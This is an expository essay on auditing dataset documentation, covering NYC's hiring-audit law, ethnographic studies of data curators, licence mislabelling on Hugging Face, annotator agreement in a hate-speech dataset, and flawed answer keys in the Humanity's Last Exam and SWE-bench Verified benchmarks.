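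Adding a licence to a photograph dataset improves the dataset itself, because a cautious company can use the photographs only once they are licensed. A permanent identifier is nearly as useful, and anyone can test it by following the link. Teams that add these items only to satisfy an audit do little harm, because adding them is most of what is needed.

Consent is at the other extreme, because writing about it cannot make a passer-by in a photograph agree to anything. A false statement about consent is worse for the dataset than no statement, since readers will stop asking whether people agreed. Reflection is harder to judge, because a reviewer could see the same four-sentence positionality statement whether it came out of a long argument within the team or took ten minutes to write.

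Most elements fall between these extremes. A description of how the team removed blurred pictures helps users even if it is written late, as long as it is true. A single total hides these differences because it counts a licence and a positionality statement equally, although a reviewer can verify the first in a minute and cannot verify the second.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is close to an experiment in rewarding employers for having an audit. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

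The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum but requires employers to publish their ratios, however high or low, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it.

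Wright and colleagues tested compliance about four months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students to search for the documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and two job sites. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results describe professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed, which produced two more audit reports.

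In all, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Only 11 had posted both.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the rest broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two firms with identical software can have different duties, and each firm decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have had no such tool, sent the notice by email, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this state of public ignorance "null compliance".

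After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 different audit reports. The reports were meant for job seekers, but none explained enough for them to decide whether to apply. One employer published its audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, violate that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results. But an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the city's maximum fine is small compared with the cost of a federal case.

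Even the published figures can be misleading when data is missing. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex and none advanced. The women's true selection rate is then 40 out of 120, and its ratio to the men's rate drops from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024, showed that such missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

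When a tool scores candidates, the law's metric compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, no woman gets an interview.

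The city also did little to compare the paperwork with practice. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

The parallel with datasets is imperfect. Employers fear lawsuits and can keep an awkward report to themselves. Authors who want a paper accepted have to submit their documentation, so they are more likely to pad it than to withhold it. But a documentation audit involves only reading, without even the calculation from applicants' results that a bias audit requires. The New York case shows that a rule can produce documents, even ones with numbers in them, from which readers learn little, but it does not show that dataset authors behave the same way.

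### What defenders of audits can answer

Power never wanted to abolish audits. When his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out in 1994, he argued in The Independent that the public sector and business tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected to a narrow kind of audit that pushed out other kinds of accountability, including face-to-face ones. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he went further, writing that auditing may enhance an organisation's values as well as subvert them.

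A minimum requirement is also useful, even if some people meet it grudgingly, because a sentence about who will correct errors gives users someone to contact. NeurIPS has asked dataset authors for a maintenance plan since 2021. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* reports that 53.88 per cent of NeurIPS dataset papers covered maintenance, against 0.42 per cent of papers in data journals. The two kinds of publication differ in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap.

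The rubric's standard of excellence offers some protection against rote answers. To earn "full" on requirements, the street team would have to discuss alternatives and its own biases, which is hard to do without some thought. Discussion between reviewers also helps, since one may recognise a stock phrase that the other took for reflection. But Bhardwaj and colleagues do not score the quality of the answers, so a fluent writer, or anyone using a chatbot, can get "full" by mentioning every aspect on the list.

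The most hopeful reply is that writing can make people think. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but believe it is most likely to do good by forcing employers to pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. They have a little evidence from employers who claim to have stopped using the tools in New York. But one of those employers still used them elsewhere, which looks as much like avoiding the law as rethinking the tools.

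The useful sentence in the street team's positionality statement says that nobody on the team is blind. It earns the same point on the rubric whether it is written before the first photograph or two days before the deadline. But if someone had written it at the start, the supervisor might have invited a blind pedestrian along for a day and found out about café tables sooner.

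## The case for studying curators at work

Box-ticking would be less of a problem if every team filled in its forms honestly and had plenty of time, but ethnographers argue that the documentation would still miss many of the decisions that shape a dataset. They say people make these decisions in conversation, by improvising when a plan fails, or while repairing something that went wrong, and few of them are still on anyone's mind by the time somebody writes the documentation. A researcher who wants to know about these decisions should therefore be there when they happen.

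### Gaps in the files of a psychiatric clinic

The classic version of the argument is "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a 1967 essay by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in collaboration with his student Egon Bittner. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, a school of sociology concerned with the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together. Whittle and Mueller, in *Ethnomethodology*, describe it as a way of studying organising "as it happens".

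Garfinkel wanted to know how the outpatient psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose whom to treat. He planned to follow a group of applicants from first contact through evaluation to treatment, and to count how many the clinic lost or rejected at each stage. He had free access to the files, and his team added a form to the folders so that staff could note each contact with a patient. After a pilot, he decided that only graduate students in sociology were skilled enough to transfer information from the folders to a standard sheet. He told them to search hard and allowed them to draw inferences.

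They still left much of the sheet blank. They could find the sex of almost every patient and the age of 91 per cent, but the occupation and education of only about a third. Of the 47 items about contacts between applicants and the clinic, 18 had answers for 90 per cent of the cases, while 20 had answers for 30 per cent at most. *The Settings and Procedure of the Study* (Bittner, 2013), a chapter reprinted from Bittner's 1961 dissertation on applicants to the same clinic, describes inquiries that were lost before anyone made a record, so some people never had a folder.

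Garfinkel came to think that stricter supervision would not have helped, because the staff had good reasons for keeping the files as they did. One reason was cost, since a clinic has a fixed budget and its staff can see the use of recording a patient's age, but not of recording details that some future researcher might want.

The other reason had to do with who would read the files. The staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic, the patient and often the writer, and who could make sense of a hint, rather than for a statistician looking for facts to count. They also wrote knowing that somebody might one day question a patient's treatment, and that they would then have to show from the folder that they had dealt with the patient properly. Gaps and vague entries, which ruined the files for Garfinkel, left the staff room to do this. He concluded that a reader has to know how the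 clinic works to understand its files, and so cannot learn how it works from the files alone.

Elsewhere in the same book, he describes a related problem among his own coders. Two students coded 1,582 folders, with the usual tests of whether they agreed. To decide what a note in a folder meant, they relied on what they already knew or assumed about how the clinic ran, which was what the study was supposed to find out. The tests could not show whether their assumptions were true, because coders who share a false assumption will still agree with each other.

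The same could happen in a documentation audit. Garfinkel would probably have doubted that reviewers can fully follow Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule against guessing at the creators' thinking, because reviewers need some idea of how research teams get consent even to decide whether a sentence discusses it.

In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin reports that nurses find their clinical notes more useful than their administrative records. Yet most of the administrative records go into the patient's medical record, while most of the clinical notes are left out. The group chat in the street-photograph project serves much the same purpose as these clinical notes.

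Unlike clinic folders, datasheets are written for strangers. A team that answers the questions conscientiously will explain things that a nurse or a psychiatrist would leave out. But it is hard to know what a stranger needs. In a dissertation on managing and sharing research data, Mosconi points out that researchers have to prepare their data without knowing who, if anyone, will use it.

### Craft at a data archive

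The closest look at professional curators comes from the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), the world's largest archive of social science data. Researchers deposit survey data there, and staff clean it, disguise details that could identify respondents, and write codebooks explaining the variables. Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022), in *The Craft and Coordination of Data Curation*, interviewed 37 staff, including curators, their supervisors and the project managers who pass on the work. They compared the interviews with the archive's "tickets", online records in which curators log the hours they spend on each task.

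ICPSR has written standards, three official levels of curation, and a plan for every dataset, but Thomer and colleagues found that its curators follow no strict workflow. Some write the metadata first and others leave it until last. One fills in the required plan but also prints and scrolls through lists of how often each answer occurs in the data, and has often found problems there that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A long-serving curator said of the standards, "They're somebody's opinion that got put down and then set as a standard." *Data-Based Craft*, by Hopf, Joshi and colleagues, also describes data work as a craft, based on 65 interviews with data scientists.

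Curators reconstruct parts of the tickets after the fact, so the tickets are not a true running record of the work. One curator works on everything at once and often remembers to update the ticket only near the end: "Oh shoot, I have to go update the ticket." The entries also show that people talked to one another but include little about what they discussed. Thomer and colleagues had to learn from the interviews that curators and supervisors were negotiating how much work a dataset needed, or how to protect respondents whose answers might identify them.

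Not all of this matters to someone who uses the data. Thomer and colleagues stress that the curators reach a standard result by different routes. If two routes lead to the same codebook, the user loses nothing by not knowing who wrote the metadata first. The finding is a good reason to distrust workflow diagrams but a weaker one to distrust the documents that accompany the data. The discussions about respondents' privacy matter more to the user because they can lead to changes in the data itself.

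ICPSR is also unusual in that it employs about 30 full-time curators to work on data that other people collected, whereas machine-learning datasets often come from a few researchers with a deadline.

### How the reasons get lost

*Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* (Muller and Strohmayer, 2022) explains how information can disappear in a project even though nobody hides it. It describes data preparation as a stack of layers, where each person works on one layer and takes the layers below for granted. The essay draws on other people's studies and reports no fieldwork of its own.

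Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people in a survey didn't state their income. One analyst fills the gaps with the median income. A second removes people with extreme incomes, without knowing which figures the first filled in. A third divides income by household size and passes the result to the person who trains the model. Each step is reasonable, but the remaining incomes all look equally reliable, and nobody can undo the first step.

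Muller and Strohmayer contrast this with ordinary programming. Programmers also ignore details they don't need, but they can usually open the source code when one becomes important. Ignoring details is useful as long as somebody can recover them. *Memory Undone* (2026), an account of work in progress on memory in data systems, also points to the benefits of forgetting, which can help people focus and can remove harmful influences.

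The reasons for decisions about a dataset are particularly easy to lose. Pine and Liboiron, cited by Muller and Strohmayer, observed that plans for collecting data often omit them from the start. Teams then depart from the plan when data turns out to be expensive or hard to get, and they rarely write down why. When several people label the same item and disagree, the team usually keeps only one answer, so later users can't tell whether the labellers agreed.

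The people who made a dataset can often still give the reasons for their choices if somebody asks. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 creators of well-known machine-learning datasets for about an hour each. One of them, Gould, helped make a dataset of videos in which people assemble IKEA furniture. The team wanted a balance of men and women, but most volunteers were students from its own computer science department, and only a quarter were women. The team was short of time and money, and Gould explained that "we didn't want to throw out data that we'd already collected".

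*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a second paper from the same interviews, describes a consequence of the imbalance. A standard program for detecting body posture did worse on the women in the videos than on the men. The team suspected that clothing, including the headscarves some Iranian participants wore, was part of the cause. A datasheet could give the proportion of women, but a reader would need Gould's account to learn that the team had tried for balance and run out of money, which is useful to anyone planning a similar dataset.

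Some creators of very large datasets could not have described the contents in detail because they had rarely looked at them. One who had worked on C4, a huge collection of web text, said, "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit." An ethnographer watching that work would mainly have learned that nobody was reading the web pages.

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset intended to be fair by their own definition. These curators had thought hard about the people in their data but still described many compromises. One included only Spanish and Arabic because there was no training data for the other languages on their list. Some used categories they believed were wrong, either because their field expected them or because nothing better was available. A reader who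 sees only the finished categories would naturally assume that the curators approved of them.

### How a field study is done

All three studies relied on interviews, and none of the researchers watched people at work, as Thomer and colleagues acknowledge. Ethnographers have also studied particular AI datasets by joining or staying close to the teams that made them. Such studies follow a fairly standard course, and the street-photograph project can serve as an example.

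Before starting, the ethnographer needs the supervisor's agreement and an ethics board's approval, and the students and labellers should be free to refuse. Three of the eight researchers in the ICPSR study worked at the archive themselves. Being an insider makes it easier to get access and understand the jargon, though some people may be less frank with a colleague.

The ethnographer then decides how far to take part. If she labels photographs herself, she will soon learn which cases the instructions don't cover. But some of the labels will then be hers, and she may begin to care about the project's success. Mosconi, who belonged to the community she studied and designed tools for it, found that she could not separate investigating from designing and evaluating.

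During the day, the ethnographer jots down times, actions and exact phrases. She writes up these notes the same evening, before she forgets what they meant, and keeps her observations separate from her interpretations. An entry might read, "15.40. Labeller asks in chat about café tables. Supervisor answers in two minutes. Labeller goes on to the next photograph." Below it, she might ask whether anyone thought of the photographs they had already labelled.

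The next day, she asks the supervisor. He is surprised by the question and says that he only explained what "blocked" had always meant. He thinks of his message as a clarification, which is why nobody went back and why he would not think to report it as a change in the labelling rules. She had what happened in her notes, but she learned how he understood it by interviewing him.

After several months, she may have hundreds of pages of notes and transcripts. To find patterns in them, she marks passages with short descriptive labels, such as "rule settled in chat" or "earlier work left alone". Researchers call this coding, though it doesn't involve programming. Zhao and colleagues started with labels taken from earlier research. Four of the researchers coded the same interview independently, discussed the differences and revised the labels. They did the same with a second interview before dividing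 up the rest.

Some researchers also measure agreement between coders, much as auditors do. Thomer and colleagues used Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance:

pi = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 passages into two categories and agree on 85. If they use each category half the time overall, they would agree on about 50 passages by chance. Scott's pi is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Thomer and colleagues aimed for 0.70 in each group of staff and reached it in all but two small groups. As with an audit, high agreement between coders doesn't establish whether the people in the transcripts described their work correctly.

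The ethnographer therefore checks her interpretation against other material. In this project, she could compare the time of the chat message with the times stored in the label files, and see whether anyone changed an early label afterwards. She looks for cases that don't fit, such as a rule the team did apply to earlier photographs. She may also show a draft to the people it describes, who can correct mistakes but may dislike even a fair portrayal.

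Finally, the ethnographer writes up the study, usually giving participants pseudonyms. Zhao and colleagues refer to people by numbers. Orr and Crawford let participants choose whether to be identified by their own name, by the name of their dataset, or not at all, so that those who wanted credit could have it. A pseudonym gives little protection if the dataset is famous and only four people made it, so the ethnographer may have to leave out details that would help readers judge her account.

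Interviews are much quicker than ethnography and let researchers compare many projects. Orr and Crawford covered 18 creators in about three months, while an ethnographer might have spent that time with one team. But they had only about an hour with each creator to discuss a dataset's whole history, and could hear only about what the creator remembered, recognised as a decision and was willing to mention. Gould remembered why the IKEA dataset had few women because the team had worried about it. An interviewer would be unlikely to hear about the café tables, which nobody had worried about.

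### Unasked, tacit or withheld

The ethnographers are right that much of curators' work is never documented, but the reasons vary, and a better documentation form would address some of them.

| Why it is missing | Street photographs | Published studies | Would a better form help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | The rule about café tables | Why the IKEA dataset has few women | Yes, if the team answers while it still remembers |
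| Tacit: people can't fully put it into words | The student's eye for a blurred picture | How an ICPSR curator spots a problem while scrolling | Partly, for example by including borderline cases |
| Withheld: someone doesn't want to tell | The two discarded ways of splitting the data | What a vendor pays its workers | Rarely |

Missing information counts against documentation as such only if it is tacit or withheld. If it is missing because nobody asked for it, an auditor can reply that the template needs another question. For the café tables, that question might be "What did you tell the labellers after they had started, and did you recheck their earlier labels?", which the street team could answer in two sentences.

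Proposals from some of the auditors' critics support this reply. Muller and Strohmayer want data tools to keep a history of every change and, where appropriate, the reason for it. They also propose software that keeps a running count of how many people from each group a curator has excluded. Hutchinson and colleagues' implementation diary has a similar purpose. All of these would record reasons before people forget them, which is not possible with a form completed in the week of the deadline.

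One weakness of this reply, however, is that somebody has to know what to ask. The question about café tables is obvious only to a person who has seen such a message arrive. Fieldwork can improve the form by showing which questions it should include. Another weakness is that more questions take more time, as Garfinkel pointed out. At ICPSR, documentation and metadata already accounted for about 12 per cent of curators' logged hours.

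Managers can also use detailed records to watch people. Some ICPSR curators felt that the tickets let their managers micromanage them, and Thomer and colleagues conclude that "not all invisible work should be made visible". Muller and Strohmayer suggest letting curators review their own changes while showing managers only that someone altered the data. Without protection like this, people will probably write what looks good, as the clinic's staff did.

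Tacit knowledge is a more serious difficulty for auditors. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and who could not always say what they had passed on. Bhardwaj and colleagues' item on the expertise behind a dataset would prompt a team to name such skills, but the team could not convey them just by naming them.

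Even so, users of a dataset usually need to know whether its makers used their skills well, rather than learn those skills themselves, and this can be checked without watching the makers work. The doctoral student could publish 50 borderline photographs with her decision on each. If the team had kept the rejected pictures, someone else could sort a sample again and measure how much less strict she became on the last evening. An ethnographer sitting beside her might notice that she was tired and in a hurry, but could only guess how many blurred pictures she accepted.

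Withheld information limits both documentation audits and ethnography. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed believed that a vendor paid its workers fairly, but could not get the exact figures because they were confidential. The curator therefore could not have reported them in any documentation template. An ethnographer might learn more inside the vendor's office, if the vendor let her in. The companies with the most to hide may be the least likely to allow that, and Orr and Crawford found that people in the private sector were generally reluctant even to be interviewed.

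People also withhold information for good reasons. An ICPSR curator who described exactly how she had disguised a respondent could help a reader identify that person. An ethnographer who watched her do it would have to withhold the same details.

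## Does the documentation match the dataset?

An audit of documentation can show how a team curated its data only if the documentation is accurate. To check that, researchers have to compare it with evidence its writers did not control, such as a second person's labels or an expert's own solution to an exam question. They have done this mainly for licences, labels and benchmark answers, which are easier to check than a team's account of how it chose what to include.

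### Licences that change on the way

An auditor can quickly see whether a dataset has a licence, but checking whether the licence is correct takes longer because people copy, combine and upload datasets they did not make.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections. Developers use these collections to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further on examples of the behaviour they want. For each dataset, annotators gathered all the licensing information in its paper and on its hosting sites. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's own authors had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and sorted the licences by the uses they allow.

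Longpre and colleagues compared the results with the labels on three sites. The label matched for 35 per cent of the datasets on Hugging Face, 43 per cent on GitHub, where programmers share code, and 54 per cent on Papers with Code, an index of research papers and their software. The table shows the figures for Hugging Face, with non-commercial and academic-only licences merged into one "restricted" group.

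| What the authors allowed | Datasets | Labelled "commercial" on Hugging Face | Labelled "restricted" | No licence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Restricted use | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 107 | 1,289 |

Most of the mismatches are blanks. In 894 cases, Hugging Face showed no licence although the authors had chosen one, which a completeness score would catch. The 462 datasets with a commercial label are more worrying. A completeness score would count them all as fully documented, yet the annotators could confirm that the authors allowed commercial use for only 176. For 122 of the 462, the authors had restricted the use, so a company that trusted the label would break the licence. Longpre and colleagues report that 27 per cent of labels on Hugging Face are too permissive, but their figure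 also includes blanks for datasets whose licences restrict use.

They think the usual cause is that the person uploading a dataset mistakes the licence on the code in a GitHub repository for the licence on the data. The dataset's creators may have documented everything correctly.

The annotators tested one document against another, which weakens the comparison. If a dataset's creators had copied newspaper articles they had no right to license, the annotators would still have recorded the creators' licence. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms, which account for 12.3 per cent of the licences in the study, forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to develop competing ones, but lawyers could dispute whether they bind people who didn't generate the output themselves.

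In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the files of datasets labelled with permissive licences. These licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. Of the 1,015 Hugging Face datasets checked, 96.5 per cent lacked the licence text, and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a notice. Of 16,408 software applications on GitHub with the same kinds of licence, 74.2 per cent had both.

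The gap between the two sites suggests that custom is the main cause. Programmers on GitHub are used to adding a licence file, while on Hugging Face the uploader enters a label and the site displays it. A team that entered "MIT" most likely meant it. The 96.5 per cent therefore measures how often the licence text is missing, not how often the label is false, although Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the text a user cannot be sure of having permission.

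### An agreement of 0.13

Labels are harder to check than licences because there is often no authoritative version to compare them with. Researchers usually ask a second person to label the same items and measure how often the two agree.

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of 20,297 hateful social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The researchers took unusual care in making it, recruiting 13 local fact-checkers rather than anonymous workers to both find and label the passages. The paper includes a full data statement, which is similar to a datasheet but designed for language data, and covers the sources, languages and annotators.

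The fact-checkers labelled each passage as derogatory (insulting), exclusionary (calling for a group to be shut out) or dangerous (having a reasonable chance of triggering harm). A second fact-checker then labelled about 2,500 passages from each country without seeing the original labels.

Cohen's kappa is one measure of agreement between labellers. It has the same formula as Scott's pi, but it calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each labeller uses each label, instead of pooling the two labellers' frequencies. Suppose two people in the street-photograph project each label the same 100 pictures as clear or blocked.

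| | B: clear | B: blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| A: blocked | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pictures, but they would often agree by chance because A calls 90 per cent of the pictures clear and B calls 80 per cent clear. If they labelled at random in those proportions, both would choose "clear" for 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent of the pictures, and "blocked" for 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, giving an expected agreement of 74 per cent. Kappa adjusts for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. If both people had used each label half the time, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

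Maronikolakis and colleagues report these figures for the three labels:

| Country | Passages with the same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 |
| All four | 63.0% | 0.23 |

The Brazilian passages have the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. About 93 per cent of them are labelled "derogatory", so two people who each chose that label at that rate would agree on most passages by chance, which kappa corrects for.

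In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru drew attention to the Kenyan figure in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, assessing each language in a collection separately, which gave them 25 "slices". Papers had reported an agreement figure for only six of these, and Kenya's 0.13 was the lowest. Brazil and India scored lower, but their languages were outside the audit. Onuoha and colleagues call the documentation of XTREMESPEECH as a whole exemplary, but warn that a reader cannot infer from it how reliable the labels are in any one language.

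An agreement score for a whole dataset can be high even when the labels for one part of it are unreliable. Suppose two people label 900 photographs from one city and 100 from another, and each uses "clear" and "blocked" equally often in both. They agree on 90 per cent of the photographs from the first city, for a kappa of 0.80, and on 50 per cent from the second, for a kappa of 0. Together they agree on 860 of the 1,000 photographs, for an overall kappa of 0.72. The team could truthfully report 0.72, but users in the second city would be relying on labels that the two people agreed on no more often than chance.

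Counting all 5,181 Kenyan passages in XTREMESPEECH as Swahili would also greatly overstate how much Swahili the dataset contains. Only 405 of them, or about 8 per cent, are entirely in Swahili, and the rest are in English or a mixture of the two.

None of this makes the documentation false. Maronikolakis and colleagues published the figures for each country in an appendix, where they described Kenya's scores as acceptable. Kenya's ICC was 0.47, which is "fair" by the convention Bhardwaj and colleagues use for their own reviewers. This ICC describes the average of two labellers and counts near misses as partial agreement, whereas basic kappa counts all disagreements equally. An auditor would need to know which statistic a team used before interpreting its scores.

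Low agreement doesn't prove that the fact-checkers were careless. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that they collected no neutral passages, so their annotators had only the difficult distinctions to make, and that other hate-speech datasets have similar scores. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which may not correspond to any distinction that Kenyans share. The Kenyan kappa rose to 0.50 when the same fact-checkers labelled which group a passage was aimed at, which supports this explanation. Since they agreed more on the target than on the severity, the problem is probably the severity scale. The cause makes little difference to someone training a model, though, because the model would still learn distinctions on which two local experts often disagree.

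### Five minutes per question

If a benchmark's questions have right and wrong answers, an expert can check the answer key directly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects, which AI developers use to compare their models. Phan and colleagues (2025) describe two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Based on that description, a documentation auditor would have good reason to pass the dataset on quality control.

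Under the instructions in an appendix to the same paper, reviewers were to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response. It was "okay" if they lacked the background or if a question "would take more than 5 minutes to solve". They were expected to spend three to five minutes on each question. Phan and colleagues confirm that reviewers did not have to verify a long solution in full and concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines.

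The selection process made this more serious. Contributors competed for prizes of up to $5,000, and a question reached human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed to answer it. A question with a wrong official answer passes that test easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and the models solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 per cent before human review.

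FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used AI-backed analysis and human reviewers to re-check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29 per cent had incorrect or misleading answers and released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

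Phan and colleagues reported lower figures. In their audits, experts examined samples of 300 questions, and the contributors could reply to objections. The experts ultimately disagreed with an estimated 15.4 per cent of the public answers. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's work, found a rate of about 18 per cent. That rate would have been 25 per cent if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty, a rule that Phan and colleagues say is closer to FutureHouse's method.

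They defend the stricter rule by pointing out that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. That is a good reason to use several experts. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up. This may excuse the reviewers, but it also means users have to trust part of the answer key without checking it.

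Two later checks suggest that the problem extends beyond biology and chemistry. In one, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba re-examined all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The repaired and unsettled questions make up almost three-quarters of the exam, but not all of them were necessarily wrong. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score, and an unsettled question may be sound.

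Some errors were clear, however. One computer-science question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to work out how often the second model would accept the drafts if the models were identical. The official answer was less than 100 per cent, because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 100 per cent, so Zhai and colleagues corrected the key.

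Models typically scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. Some of that rise was expected, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' own answers to help find suspicious questions, though human experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also develops some of the models it tested.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), a study of how models reason, reported that 16 of the 99 physics questions it closely reviewed had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The researchers reported these errors to the exam's organisers, who had already run a public error-reporting programme, paid students to solve a sample of questions, and announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. These efforts have partly corrected the benchmark, but researchers were still finding errors well over a year after its release.

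The five-minute rule may not be the only cause, because another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had much stricter reviewers and still ran into trouble. It consists of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and discarding those with flaws.

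OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). Even if the 362 problems that were not re-examined are all sound, 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark is seriously flawed.

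The most common flaw was that tests required details the description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug using any other name would fail. A reviewer can easily miss this because the original programmer's solution passes the test. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to imagine another correct solution.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was the flawed tests. Another was that the models it tested could reproduce some of the solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. This re-check was not independent, since OpenAI had made the benchmark and sells models that had failed some of its problems. But the company was also admitting that its own quality control had fallen short.

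As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI described its 2024 review accurately. Three engineers did look at every problem. An auditor could have confirmed this and given the documentation a perfect score, even though about one problem in six was still faulty after the review.

### The case for opening the files

Cases like these lead some researchers to trust neither documentation nor fieldwork and to examine the data first. A description of a careful process is at best indirect evidence of a good result, and so is an ethnographer's account of that process. An ethnographer sitting with the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam might have seen them move on after five minutes, but somebody had to work through the questions to find out whether 5 or 25 per cent of the answers were wrong.

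Onuoha and colleagues applied the method by treating a dataset's description as a list of claims to test. They compared the description with the paper's methods section and tables, then with the repository, and finally with the released files. The paper for TukaBench, a collection of prompts for testing whether chatbots can be persuaded to give harmful answers in African languages, reports 986 Hausa prompts. The release contained 300 because its creators had not uploaded two of the components. The repository for NaijaOffens, another Hausa dataset, describes a folder of 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder does not exist.

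A reader could easily miss both problems, because the paper exists, the link works, and only someone who opens the release and counts what it contains will notice that anything is missing. Onuoha and colleagues want dataset creators to check the release against the paper before publishing, and to update one or the other if they later diverge.

Data inspection is also less vulnerable to box-ticking than a documentation audit. The street-photograph team could raise its documentation score in an afternoon by writing three paragraphs. If a conference instead had someone relabel 300 of the team's pictures, the team could improve its result only by improving the labels, provided it did not know which pictures the inspector would choose. Others who doubt an inspection can repeat it, which they cannot do with an ethnographer's three months in an office. Several groups have re-checked Humanity's Last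 Exam and published different error rates, and anyone with the questions and enough expertise can investigate why the rates differ.

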